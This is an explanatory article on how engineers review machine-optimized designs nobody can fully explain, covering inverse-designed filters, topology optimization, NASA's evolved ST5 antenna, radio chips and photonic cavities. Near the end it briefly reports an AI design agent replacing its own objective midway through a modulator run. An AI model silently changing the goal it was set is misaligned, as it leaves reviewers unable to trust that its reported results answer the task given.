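# Human review of machine-optimized designs that people cannot explain

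## How optimization produces hard-to-explain designs, and what a design review checks

In 2026 engineers in Sweden and Britain built a microwave filter from small metal squares arranged by a computer program, and it performed almost exactly as simulated. They could not tell from the layout how it worked, so they mapped the electric field above it and used the maps to partly explain it (Zhou, Bannister and colleagues, 2026, *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design*).

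An *optimizer* is a program that searches many candidate designs for one that scores well on a stated *objective*, a number to be made as large or as small as possible, such as signal gain or weight. Engineers and chemists now use optimizers on antennas, brackets, chip layouts and drug molecules, and many of the results work well. Some are also *opaque designs*, meaning that the people who build and approve them cannot explain how they work even with the full drawing in front of them. Opaque designs are awkward for *reviewers*, who must approve a design before anyone builds or uses it, and for *implementers*, the people and firms who make, install and run it. Design review developed around human designers who could answer questions about their work, and it is unclear how much of it depends on someone having the answers.

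### How an optimizer makes a design

Zhou and colleagues wanted a low-pass filter, which lets through signals below some frequency and blocks those above it. The textbook method is to choose a known arrangement of metal lines and stubs and then tune its dimensions. They instead used *inverse design*, which starts from the desired behaviour and computes a shape or structure that produces it. Ordinary simulation does the reverse, solving the equations of electromagnetism to find how a given shape behaves.

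Before any search can start, someone has to write a *specification*, which lists what a design must do and the conditions under which it must do it. From it the engineers derive the objective, which is used to score candidates. For the filter, the objective was closeness to a target response across a range of frequencies. The engineers also set constraints, which rule candidates out whatever their score. The filter's grid is already a strong constraint, since each square is either metal or bare. Designers of optical parts typically add minimum feature sizes, limits on curvature, permitted materials and manufacturing tolerances, according to *Machine Learning to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of AI in that field.

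The set of remaining candidates is usually enormous. A 13-by-13 grid in which each square has two possible states allows $2^{169}$ layouts, about $7 \times 10^{50}$. Very few of them resemble textbook designs.

Scoring a candidate requires a simulator, and good simulators are slow. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran theirs in advance on 100,000 random layouts, turned these into 400,000 examples by rotating and mirroring them, and trained a neural network to predict a layout's response at 19 frequencies between 1 and 10 gigahertz. Training took eight hours on one graphics card, and the network's average error on layouts it had not seen was 3.2%. A fast learned approximation of a physical simulation is called a *surrogate model*. It makes scoring almost instant, but *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026) warns that surrogates can fail on candidates unlike their training data.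 This matters because a search that rewards extreme scores tends to favor unusual candidates, which the surrogate's training data covers poorly. The final design still needs a full simulation or a measurement.

The search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, scores them, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats. This kind of search explores widely but needs a lot of computation, and without a surrogate it can take around 100 hours. Other optimizers follow gradients, which describe how the score would change with a small change in each variable. For a single objective, the adjoint method computes all of those gradients from two simulations, however many variables there are. However, a gradient search settles on a good design near its starting point.

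The resulting layout lets through at least 92% of a signal's power up to 7 gigahertz and less than 1% above 9.5 gigahertz. The procedure that produced it records no reason for any particular square. It scores each layout as a whole, and a square stays if layouts containing it scored well. Quite different shapes can also give nearly the same response, so the specification doesn't determine a single layout.

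### A worked example: the stiffest part for a given amount of material

*Topology optimization* computes where to put material in a part to make it as stiff or as light as possible under given loads. Its mathematics is short enough to follow in full.

The program divides the available space into small elements and gives each element $e$ a density $\rho_e$ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the loads and $\mathbf{u}$ the distances by which the loaded part moves. Their product $\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{u}$ is the *compliance*: the smaller it is, the stiffer the part. The standard problem, as Ferrari and Sigmund (2020) set it out in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, is

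$$\min_{\rho}\ \mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{u} \quad \text{subject to} \quad K(\rho)\,\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{f}, \qquad \sum_e v_e \rho_e \le V_{\max}, \qquad 0 \le \rho_e \le 1 .$$

The simulator solves $K(\rho)\mathbf{u}=\mathbf{f}$ to find the part's movement $\mathbf{u}$ under load, where $K$ is the stiffness matrix of the whole part. The second condition limits the total material, where $v_e$ is the volume of an element.

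The remaining choice is how stiff a partly filled element should be. A drilling machine or a foundry can make solid metal or a hole, and nothing in between, so the program has to discourage the in-between. It does so by scaling stiffness with a power of the density, usually the third, according to *Sequential topology optimization* (2026):

$$E_e = \rho_e^{3}\,E_0 ,$$

where $E_0$ is the stiffness of the solid material. (Real programs add a tiny stiffness to empty elements so that the equations stay solvable.) An element at half density uses 50% of the material and keeps $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the stiffness. It is a bad bargain.

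Two identical bars side by side, sharing one load and with enough material to fill only one of them, show the effect on a search. If the material is split evenly, the pair has $0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25$ of the stiffness of one solid bar, so it deflects four times as far under the same load. With three quarters of the material in one bar and a quarter in the other, the stiffness rises to about 0.44 of the solid bar's, and with all of it in one bar, it is 1. If stiffness were proportional to density, all three arrangements would be equally stiff and nothing would push the search toward any of them.

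In a real part, the loads determine which elements fill up. The program starts from a uniform grey, solves for the part's movement under the loads, and computes how much a little more material in each element would reduce the compliance. That gain is $3\rho_e^2\,\mathbf{u}_e^{T}\mathbf{k}_0\mathbf{u}_e$, where $\mathbf{u}_e$ is the movement at the element's corners and $\mathbf{k}_0$ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element. Elements with a large gain become denser and elements with a small gain become less dense, by a limited amount each round. The program resets the threshold between large and small each round to keep the total material within the allowance, then solves again. Ferrari and Sigmund do this in 99 lines of code, and their main test case is a beam of 30,000 elements.

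So we can partly explain why each bit of the finished part is there, because removing it would raise the compliance by an amount that anyone can compute. But engineers use *design rationale* to mean the reasons why each feature of a design is there, such as that a particular rib stops a particular plate from buckling. The formula above has no term for buckling, which Ferrari and Sigmund leave to later work.

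Engineers can understand simple optimized brackets fairly well by following the load along the struts. Optical parts are often much harder to understand. Lalanne and Miller (2026), in *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design*, compare their patterns to Swiss cheese and complain that researchers now combine an opaque search with an equally opaque simulation.

### What exactly is unknown

People who call a design unexplained can mean quite different things by it.

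People who call a design unexplainable may mean that nobody knows how the search arrived at it. To address this, Memery, Denamganai and colleagues (2025), in *xInv*, modify a simulator to emit short plain-language notes while an optimizer runs, and a language model then turns the notes into an account of the run. An engineer could learn from such an account why the optimizer moved metal into one corner of a layout in round 40, but not necessarily how the layout filters a signal.

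Or they may mean that nobody knows how the finished design works. The field maps of the microwave filter were meant to help with this. At frequencies that the filter lets through, they showed a connected path of metal carrying the wave from input to output, much as an ordinary line would. Around the path is a one-square gap and, beyond that, isolated squares, which may slow the wave down. Near the cutoff, the maps showed standing waves. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the behaviour "somewhat" matches that of conventional filters made from coupled lines. This comparison helps explain how the filter works, but only loosely.

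The last possibility is that nobody knows what each feature is for. According to *Interpretable Geometry Sensitivity for Inverse Design of Integrated Photonics* (2025), optimized layouts for optical chips often contain small, odd-looking features that engineers struggle to interpret, check against manufacturing rules, and debug when the measured part departs from simulation. Makers of pixelated radio chips have the same trouble, and Zhou and Sengupta (2026) write in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* that no established method exists for finding out what went wrong. Some features may also serve no purpose. Since many layouts perform about equally well, a search can leave in pieces of metal that make no difference, and a reviewer cannot tell from the drawing which pieces matter. For the filter, the field maps roughly explained how the whole device works, but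 not what each of the 169 squares does.

An implementer who receives only the finished design does not have the history of the search. A layout behaves the same way whether a genetic algorithm or a lucky guess produced it. Human designers cannot always say where an idea came from, and reviewers do not usually insist that they do, but ask how the design works and why its parts are there.

### What a design review does

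The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, defines a design review as a documented, comprehensive and systematic examination of a design (FDA, 1997). Reviewers should judge whether the requirements are adequate and whether the design can meet them, and identify problems. At least one reviewer should have no direct responsibility for the work, on the principle that people too close to a design overlook its errors. Reviewers should also have technical competence and experience at least comparable to the developers'. This rule is hard to interpret when a search program produced the design.

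A design review draws on evidence from *verification*, which checks that a design meets its specification, and *validation*, which checks that the specification captures what is needed in use. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA describes verification as showing that the product was made right and validation as showing that it was the right product. Verification requires an exact specification. The FDA gives the example of a catheter that must withstand repeated flexing, a requirement too vague to check. If the requirement is instead that the catheter survive being coiled to a diameter of 50 millimetres and straightened fifty times without cracking, a technician can check it in an afternoon without knowing how the catheter was designed.

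Validation draws on a different sort of knowledge, that of how a device will be used. FDA describes a small manufacturer whose advisory surgeons all admired a new device. Two operating-room nurses, who would be among its main users, joined the final review and disliked several features, so the manufacturer changed the design. Neither the surgeons nor the nurses needed to know how the device worked inside. FDA's usual order is verification, review, validation, and then another review. Its newer training slides on ISO 13485, the international quality standard for medical devices, are still organized around the same stages.

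Within a review, engineers do several distinct things, and these depend on understanding the design to very different degrees.

Tracing a design's rationale depends entirely on the designers' explanation. In a typical review meeting, the designers explain what they did and the reviewers question them. FDA points out that designers are also most likely to know a design's weaknesses. A team that ran an optimizer can explain the objective and the constraints, but it may know no more than the reviewers about the resulting features.

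Comparing the design with known types also requires understanding, though less of it. NASA accepts verification by similarity to a "heritage" product, one with a track record. But the similarity counts only if the two designs share the features that govern their behaviour, so the reviewer has to know which features those are. With the microwave filter, the engineers saw the similarity to coupled lines only after they had measured the fields.

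Recalculating a design's performance takes much less understanding than explaining it. An independent engineer who feeds the filter's layout into a second simulator will get its response without knowing why the squares are where they are, though the engineer does need to understand the physics and the loads. According to Standards for Highways, Britain has required an independent check of the design and computations of road structures since several bridges failed during construction in the early 1970s, including Milford Haven in Wales and the Yarra bridge in Australia. Under the 2025 edition of the rules, since replaced, another engineer from the same team may check the simplest structures, but a separate organisation must check those in the highest category. The weakness of recalculation is that it covers only what the checker chooses to calculate. A checker who recomputes the compliance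 of an optimized bracket will get the right number but won't find out whether the bracket could buckle.

People can test a design without understanding it, which is much of the appeal of testing. Someone attaches the filter to an instrument and reads off the curve. But understanding helps in choosing the tests, because an engineer who knows how a part works knows where it is likely to be sensitive. NASA notes that testing produces data at discrete points under controlled conditions, so somebody must decide which points to test and what to infer about the gaps between them.

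The remaining task, asking what could go wrong, is the one that an opaque design hinders most. In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers consider how each element of a product might fail and what would follow. NASA observes that this often turns up new concerns, which then lead to extra verification. Reviewers can ask of any design what happens if it gets wet, gets hot or is dropped. More specific questions, such as which squares of the filter can be slightly too large before the cutoff shifts, require some idea of what the squares do. Without that, somebody has to simulate the variations one by one, which covers only those that people thought of.

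### Four kinds of design and three views

Most of the cases involve four kinds of design. Optimizers shape or arrange the metal in antennas and radio parts to steer and filter signals, and one antenna found by such a search has flown in space. Topology optimization reduces structural parts such as brackets, beams and frames to the material that carries load. Chip layout programs decide where the blocks of a circuit go and how wires connect them, and every layout must pass *sign-off*, a fixed set of checks, before manufacture. Search programs and generative models propose molecules, including drugs and proteins, that bind a target in the laboratory, sometimes before anyone can explain why they bind.

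There are roughly three views on how to review designs that people cannot explain. Some hold that measured performance is enough, so if a part meets its specification under test, an explanation is welcome but not necessary. Others want a design understood before anyone trusts it. Lalanne and Miller lean this way, although they don't object to black-box tools themselves and ask for understanding alongside them. The third view concerns future designers so much more capable than people that no human review could keep up with them. Its critics reply that checking a design can be far easier than finding it.

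## The view that measured performance is enough

Someone who holds this view would approve the microwave filter based on its measured curve. The field maps later partly explained the filter, but it worked just as well before anyone made them. Few engineers hold the view this strictly, though many act on it, and the case for it is stronger than it may sound.

An engineer learns about a part by measuring it, while an explanation of the part is a simplified account that can sound right and still be wrong. A layout also behaves the same way whoever or whatever produced it, so reviewers who would accept a measured curve from a filter drawn by a person have little reason to reject the same curve from a filter found by automated search.

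Testing also requires less trust in the designer. A mistaken designer can give a persuasive explanation, and reviewers who know less than the designer may not catch the mistake. Reviewers who test the design on their own instruments don't have to rely on that explanation. Refusing every unexplained design would also mean giving up some that work better than any that people can explain. The best-documented example is an antenna that flew in space in 2006.

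### The Space Technology 5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission put three small satellites into orbit for three months to test new technology and measure the Earth's magnetic field. Each weighed about 25 kilograms and carried two antennas, one on the top and one on the bottom. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003) set out what an antenna had to do in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*.

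- Its *gain* had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the satellite's axis. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction compared with that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. On the dBic scale, 0 means equal to the ideal antenna, 3 about twice as strong and −5 about a third as strong.
- Its *voltage standing wave ratio* had to stay under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8.47 gigahertz and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency of 7.21 gigahertz. This ratio measures how much of the signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. At 1.2, less than 1% of the power does.
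- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide.

The contract went to the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University. Its engineers used their own expertise and standard design software to produce a quadrifilar helix, four wires wound around a common axis. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center worked on the same problem separately, using genetic algorithms.

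The Ames group used its experience with wire antennas to decide on four identical arms of bent wire, each turned 90 degrees from the next, so the search had to find only one arm. The group ran two genetic algorithms that encoded the arm differently.

One algorithm allowed the arm to branch and encoded it as a short program for drawing it. One command moved forward, laying down wire of a given length and thickness, and three others rotated by a given angle about the x, y or z axis. A branch in the program produced a branch in the wire. Such a program specifies the shape but doesn't explain the reasons for it. The program for the best branching antenna had runs of up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough.

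The other algorithm produced arms without branches. It encoded the arm as a list of coordinates, three for each point where the wire bends or ends, so an arm with four segments took 12 numbers.

The branching algorithm tried to make the following score as small as possible:

$$F = V \times G \times O, \qquad G = 1 + 0.1\sum_{d}\max(0,\ 0.5 - g_d), \qquad O = 1 + 0.1\,N$$

Here $g_d$ is the gain in direction $d$, and the sum runs over nearly 800 directions spaced 5 degrees apart. $N$ is the number of those directions in which the gain falls below 0.01 dBic. $V$ is the product of the two standing wave ratios after the algorithm adds twice any excess over 1.25 on the receiving side and over 1.15 on the transmitting side, and treats anything below 1.1 as 1.1.

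Suppose a candidate has a ratio of 1.30 on the receiving side and 1.12 on the transmitting side, and its gain is too low in one direction, at −0.5. The receiving ratio becomes $1.30 + 2 \times 0.05 = 1.40$, so $V = 1.40 \times 1.12 \approx 1.57$. The one weak direction makes $G = 1.1$ and $O = 1.1$. The score is about 1.90, compared with 1.21 for a candidate with nothing wrong.

The formula contains only quantities that can be measured on the finished antenna, and nothing about the shape of the wire, so the objective is nearly the same as the acceptance test. The engineers used their judgment to set the margins. They aimed for a gain of 0.5 rather than the required 0 to allow for errors in the simulation. To allow for imprecise manufacture, they also had the program score each candidate several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire thickness, and keep the worst score.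 The non-branching algorithm had a simpler objective, the squared shortfall below a target of 3 dBic, summed over directions and both frequencies.

A satellite 13 to 15 wavelengths across takes a lot of computing to simulate, so during the search the group modelled each antenna on an infinite flat plate. They then checked the good designs on a plate with the size and shape of the satellite's top, and built and tested the best antenna from each algorithm. The initial design took about 10 hours on 80 personal computers, according to SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*.

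The branching antenna met the gain requirement in tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber with walls that absorb radio waves. It had 2 to 4 decibels of gain over a wider range of angles than the helix. Its standing wave ratios were slightly over the limits, which the group blamed on a mismatch in the test equipment. They predicted that proper matching would bring the ratios within the specification, and they called the antenna fully compliant partly on the basis of that prediction.

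The contractor's helix did not strictly meet the gain requirement. Mission managers still accepted it because it came closer to a second pattern they had listed as desirable, with 2 dBic at 80 degrees and 4 dBic at 90. In 2004 Lohn, Hornby and Linden cited the helix's shortfall when they entered their evolved antenna in a competition for machine-made results that rival human ones, although they described the antennas as comparable in performance in the same entry. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, and the helix took about five.

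### A new orbit and a new antenna

The mission's orbit then changed. NASA had planned to launch the satellites as passengers on a larger rocket, into an orbit reaching about 35,000 kilometres. Carlisle, Webb and Slavin (2004) explain in *Space Technology 5* that no shared ride became available, so the project moved to a small rocket of its own. That rocket could reach only a much lower orbit, between 300 and 4,500 kilometres. The antennas now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40 degrees of the axis, a region the original requirements had left out.

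The four-armed antenna could not do this because its symmetry prevents it from radiating straight along its axis, as Linden, Hornby and colleagues point out. They therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches because they had found branched wires difficult to make precisely enough. In the objective, they gave each angle its own target and weight, and counted gain below a set floor three times as heavily as an ordinary shortfall. They replaced the count of weak directions with a penalty for uneven gain around the axis, because the satellites would be spinning.

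In less than a month, the group modified the software, evolved a new antenna that looked like a bent paperclip, and built a prototype. Tests in the Goddard chamber confirmed that it met the new requirements. This speed was probably the most useful thing about the method for a mission two years past its critical design review, with flight hardware already under construction.

The new antenna went through the same approval process as every other component. *Space Technology 5*, which Carlisle and Webb wrote after the mission, describes a full programme of qualification and acceptance tests for each component. Engineers then tested the assembled satellites for vibration, shock, electromagnetic interference, and heat and cold in a vacuum. The satellites went into orbit on 22 March 2006, each with an evolved antenna on one side and a helix on the other. The evolved antennas were the first computer-evolved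 hardware in space. Ground controllers used them throughout the three-month mission, and Carlisle and Webb report that they "performed very well". NASA's *Enabling Technologies* gives the result as "Operated well within specification."

On a mock-up of the satellite, two helices together reached 38% efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The contractor had shaped the helix for the original orbit, so the comparison between human and evolved designs is not quite fair. Still, Victor Sank, the mission's communications lead, says in Microwave Journal's *JEM Engineering Builds Antenna for Space* that the mission would have specified evolved antennas for all six positions if the team had known about them in time.

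The mission is good evidence that an unfamiliar design can pass an ordinary approval process and then do its job. It is weaker evidence about long-term reliability, since it involved three evolved antennas for three months, on a mission meant to try new things. The antenna was also only partly opaque, since the group could predict from symmetry that the four-armed version would fail at the new orbit, though they could not give a reason for each bend.

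### Radio chips that look like QR codes

More recent radio chips are harder to understand. These chips send and receive signals in phones, car radars and satellites. Patterned metal connects their transistors and splits, combines and filters the signals. Designers usually start from a standard pattern and adjust it, as *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* describes. In December 2024, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published an inverse-design method for such chips in *Nature Communications*.

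Like the designers of the microwave filter, the group trained neural networks as surrogate models. The networks predict how much of a signal entering any metal pattern at each connection comes out at each of the others, and the program searches for a pattern whose predicted behaviour is close to the target. According to The Engineer, a British trade magazine, this takes minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. The group designed the metal together with the transistor circuits around it, had working chips made, and measured them. In *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Toohey (2026) summarizes Sengupta's own account, in which the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

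Sengupta told The Engineer that humans "cannot really understand" the patterns, "but they can work better." He also insisted that the method does not replace human designers, because the program sometimes produces faulty arrangements, including elements that don't work, and people have to correct them.

Designers probably use measurements to correct patterns that nobody understands. If a full simulation shows that a pattern doesn't do what the network predicted, the designer can reject it or start the search again. The designer also understands the circuit that the pattern has to serve, which helps in choosing a sensible target. Neither checking the pattern nor choosing the target requires an explanation of the pattern, so both of Sengupta's remarks are compatible with relying on measured performance.

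By 2026 a group at the University of Southern California had dropped the neural network. Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student there, starts from an ordinary shape such as a spiral and lets a program add or remove small squares of metal at random, on as many as seven layers. After every change the program runs a full simulation, and it keeps the change only if the circuit improves. One component has about $10^{324}$ possible layouts, and Chenna estimates that generating enough data to train a network would take decades. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, reports that a commercial factory made the chips with its standard process and that the power amplifiers exceeded 30% efficiency. Chenna cannot explain why the shapes work, and neither can Hossein Hashemi, the professor supervising the work, who has designed such chips for nearly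 30 years.

This is a purer example of the view than the antenna because every step in the search compares performance, and the two people best placed to explain the result say they can't. It is still a laboratory result, without years of use in phones.

The Princeton work has moved from single components toward whole chips. Toohey reports that a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, now takes about six minutes to produce a layout ready for manufacture. IMS's *AI-Enabled End-to-End RF and RFIC Design* (2026), the abstract of a talk at a microwave engineering symposium, describes combining such methods with reinforcement learning to go from a specification to the layout file that a factory needs. If this works well, fewer of the steps will be handled by someone who could explain them.

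### The same requirements for every design

Participants at a NASA astrophysics workshop in March 2025 did not think reviewers should ask more of a machine's design than of a person's. Crill and Siegler (2025), in *NASA Astrophysics Division Workshop Summary Report*, write that the main difficulty with AI-generated designs is validating them, and that the requirements for doing so are "no different from those applied to conventional, non-AI designs." They expect NASA's existing verification and testing practices to remain the foundation. For early demonstrations, they suggest commercial flights or Class D missions, the class in which NASA accepts the most risk.

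The report summarizes a discussion among about 60 participants, so it isn't agency policy, but it describes what happened with the Space Technology 5 antenna. Elsewhere it calls for "trust and explainability in AI tools" and for systems that act as co-pilots, not black boxes. The two positions are consistent if the explanations concern the tool and the tests concern the part. An engineer can want to know why a program recommends a bracket design and still approve the bracket based on a load test.

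Applying the same requirements to a machine-optimized design as to a human one does not always give the same assurance. A human designer's explanation often fills gaps between tests, even though no one has written it down as a requirement. If the explanation is missing and the written requirements stay the same, reviewers know less about the machine-optimized design than they would about a human one.

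### London's argument about accuracy

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, defended a similar position about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Some critics held that doctors should not rely on diagnostic programs whose reasoning nobody can follow, even accurate ones, because they owe patients reasons. London replied that doctors already make many decisions they cannot explain, such as prescribing aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain.

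The value of an explanation depends on whether the theory behind it is sound. In medicine the theory is often incomplete and sometimes wrong, and doctors have adopted treatments that had a plausible mechanism but turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that in such a field, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and checking its accuracy by experience. Choosing an explainable program over a more accurate one would then harm patients without giving them reliable reasons. London still holds that regulators should limit each program to the specific tasks on which it has been shown to be accurate.

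London's main reason for distrusting explanations mostly doesn't apply to antennas and chips, because the theory of electromagnetism is about as sound as theories get. But sound theory also supports the performance view, because a simulator can apply the full equations to every piece of metal. A reviewer can therefore predict with some confidence what an opaque layout will do, even if no one can give a short account of how it works. London's argument applies more directly to drug discovery, where simulation is much less reliable and reviewers have to rely on experiments.

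People also measure different things for different designs. A diagnostic program makes thousands of separate decisions, and its accuracy is the share it gets right. An antenna is one design that has to work in many conditions, so testing it means sampling those conditions.

### What the view assumes

The view holds only if the tests cover the conditions of use. The first evolved antenna met its gain requirement but was useless for the mission, because the requirement was written for an orbit that the satellites would never reach. Chamber measurements had shown the weakness, a steep drop in gain within 20 degrees of the axis, but no one objected because the specification did not cover those angles.

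This partly supports the view, since the data exposed the problem without any theory of the antenna. The remedy would be to measure under more conditions than the specification requires. That is practical for an antenna, because the main conditions are direction and frequency, and a chamber can cover nearly all the directions that matter. It is much less practical for a part that must survive decades of weather, wear and misuse in combinations that nobody has listed, and parts do fail under untested conditions.

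The view also assumes that the deployed devices match the one tested. A carefully made prototype may differ from mass-produced copies, and an oddly shaped design may be sensitive to differences that a conventional one would tolerate. This is why the Ames group added random errors to its simulations and gave up on branching wires. The Southern California group restricts its search to layouts that existing factories can make. The FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* reports that its inverse-designed devices keep their performance under small manufacturing variations. Engineers can check all of this by measurement if they test enough copies.

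Relying on measured performance is harder when a design changes after testing. An engineer who understands a design can often argue that moving one screw hole leaves the earlier test results valid. Without an explanation, nobody can make that argument, so even a small change means running the tests again. People will want to make many changes when a program can return a new layout in six minutes.

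## The view that a design should be understood before it is trusted

An engineer who understands a design can defend a small change to it, and may also know how close the design comes to the best that physics allows, whether it will tolerate imperfect manufacture, what to alter if it falls short, and which of its ideas will work in the next project. People who hold this view think that measurement alone provides too little of that knowledge.

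Lalanne and Miller, optics researchers at the University of Bordeaux and Yale, make the most detailed case for understanding a design before trusting it. They call the combination of opaque search and opaque simulation "black-squared". A neural network generates a shape for reasons that nobody can determine by inspecting the network, and the simulation returns a score without showing which physical effects produced it.

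Lalanne and Miller use the history of gratings, finely grooved surfaces that split light into separate beams, to explain how a simulation can solve equations that physicists know well and still hide how a design works. Computers were weak in the 1970s, so researchers wrote the light above and below a grating as a sum of simple waves, some travelling away and others dying out near the surface. The result showed which waves carried energy away. Modern programs usually divide space into small cells and surround them with an artificial layer that absorbs whatever reaches it. This works for almost any shape, but it hides the separate waves. Researchers also seldom calculate a structure's natural resonances now, although these contain the most basic information about how it behaves.

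Lalanne and Miller argue that people should try to understand optimized devices, rather than use them the way some physicists use quantum mechanics, without worrying about what it means. They say a patterned piece of silicon is nowhere near as mysterious. To test understanding, they suggest asking whether the designer can state the limits on a device's performance and explain where those limits come from.

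### A scatterer for augmented-reality glasses

One of their examples is a device for augmented reality, in which a display adds images to the user's view of the world. The device should scatter light strongly at the display's wavelength, from many angles, and let all other light through.

A group that included Miller first applied topology optimization to a surface divided into pixels. The resulting designs scattered light only within a band 1/30 as wide as the frequency, or about 18 nanometres for green light with a wavelength of 540 nanometres, but they worked over a range of only ±12 degrees.

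The group then tried reasoning from known physics. Two fine patterns with slightly different spacing form a moiré pattern when they overlap, and such structures can have "flat bands", resonances whose frequency hardly changes with the direction of the light. The group used this idea to design simple structures with only two adjustable parameters, which stayed within the same 1/30 band over ±45 degrees.

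The simple structures scored worse on the optimization objective because they scattered much more light outside the band. Anyone who went by the score alone would have dropped them. But the group noticed that the unwanted scattering resembled reflections between the two faces of a thin film, which engineers usually reduce with an anti-reflection coating. The group added a thin film, optimized it separately, and produced structures that beat the original optimized ones on every measure.

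The original search could not have found this answer, because the film was not one of its variables. *HALO* (2026), which describes a language-model system for setting up optical design problems, says more generally that optimizers work well once somebody has fixed the variables, the simulator and the objective. A search that included a film from the start might have found an equally good design. So the example is good evidence that understanding helps people set up a problem, but weaker evidence that they need to understand the finished pattern.

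The result is also hard to check, because Lalanne and Miller cite the paper on the scatterer as still in preparation, and in their own article they don't report the amount of background scattering or how thoroughly the group ran the optimizer. However, Chao, Amaolo and colleagues (2025) recall a similar finding in *Bounds as blueprints*, where they note that plain ring-shaped structures beat topology optimization in some of their earlier work on large devices made of low-loss materials.

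Lalanne and Miller write that today's AI agents optimize well but fall short in understanding. Two months later, Kharel, Khavasi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Autonomous agentic design for photonics* that they gave commercial coding assistants a simulator, a set of rules and a journal, and let them design optical parts. For a tight bend in a light-carrying channel, an agent replaced the circular arc with a curve that tightens gradually, then tapered the width and shifted the bend slightly inward. This cut the loss from about 10% to 2.5% within 50 attempts, and an optics engineer could explain each change. For an electrode, the agent wrote in its journal that packing metal rails closer together would raise the capacitance. The simulation showed that neighbouring rails shield one another, so the agent lengthened the rails instead.

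A journal like this closely resembles the design rationale that reviewers ask for, but they would still have to check its accuracy. They would also have to read it closely, since the agent replaced its own objective halfway through a run to design a modulator, a device that writes data onto light.

### A cavity explained twice

The other main example is the optical cavity, which has a long published record. An optical cavity traps light, and its quality factor, Q, measures how long the light stays. In 2003 a group that included Takashi Asano and Susumu Noda etched a regular grid of holes into a thin silicon slab, left out three holes in a row, and trapped light in the gap. They then moved the hole at each end of the gap outward by about 60 nanometres, and Q rose roughly tenfold, to 45,000.

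The group explained this as "gentle confinement". If the trapped light ends abruptly at the edge of the gap, some wave components can escape into the air, so the light should fade out gradually. Lalanne and Miller object that every cavity with a high Q has few such components. Gentle confinement describes a good cavity but doesn't identify the effect of moving the holes. Researchers still explain cavities this way. *Designing low-loss cavities across the band-gap of photonic crystal slabs* (2025) explains an optimized three-hole cavity by showing that the optimization pushed wave components out of the range in which they escape.

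Sauvan, Lalanne and Hugonin (2005), in *Slow-wave effect and mode-profile matching in Photonic Crystal microcavities*, treated the cavity as light bouncing between two mirrors, with the holes at each end acting as a mirror. In their model

$$Q = \frac{\pi}{1-R}\left(\frac{2L\,n_g}{\lambda_0} + p\right).$$

Here $R$ is the fraction of the light's power that a mirror reflects, $L$ is the length of the gap, and $\lambda_0$ is the wavelength. The number $n_g$ is how many times slower the light travels along the gap than in empty space, and $p$ allows for how far the light penetrates into the mirrors. Q rises if the mirrors lose less light or if the light moves more slowly.

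Moving the holes cut the mirror loss, $1-R$, about fivefold at any given wavelength, because the shifted holes ease the change from a wave that travels along the gap to one that dies away inside the mirror. It also moved the resonance to a longer wavelength, where the mirrors reflect better still and the light travels at about half its previous speed.

The model agreed well with full simulations and with the measurements, and it helped with the next design in ways that a measured Q of 45,000 could not. The calculations put the best shift at 18% of the hole spacing, for a twentyfold gain, whereas the experimenters had used 15%. A cavity with four missing holes should have a Q above 250,000. Lalanne and Miller add that designers can use slow light in ring resonators, and gradual transitions in cavities shaped like beams or pillars.

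Later results are less favourable to their view. *Fine-tuned high-Q photonic-crystal nanocavity* reports that the original group kept using its own rule, adjusted six holes, and reached a Q of 100,000. Other designers later raised the theoretical Q of the three-hole cavity to about 4 million. Some used a genetic algorithm to adjust five parameters. Others, who calculated where light was leaking out and adjusted nine parameters accordingly, did no better.

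Shibata, Asano and Noda (2021), in *Fabrication and characterization of an L3 nanocavity*, then made and measured a version in which a machine-learning search had adjusted 25 parameters at once. Its theoretical Q is 29 million, and their best specimen reached 4.3 million, about twice the previous record for this type of cavity. When they examined the light inside the design, they found that along the middle of the cavity it followed a curve with small ripples instead of the bell-shaped curve that the group had aimed for in 2003. In theory the rippled curve leaks less, so the search had improved on the human rule, though people could explain the improvement only afterwards.

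### Limits and tolerances

Engineers can find out how close a design is to a physical limit without explaining the design. Chao and colleagues show how for a structure that increases the power given off by a small light source nearby. Any real structure must conserve energy in every small region of its material. The program searches over possible light fields instead of shapes, and it relaxes the problem so that it also admits some fields that no structure could produce. The relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and since it allows everything a real structure can do and more, its best score $D$ cannot be lower than the best real score $f^*$. For any particular design with score $f$,

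$$f \le f^* \le D.$$

If $f$ is half of $D$, nobody can improve the design by more than a factor of two. The group's best designs for its largest devices came within that factor of $D$, and were several times better than those from ordinary topology optimization. A reviewer can use $D$ to judge how much room for improvement is left, but not to learn how the design works.

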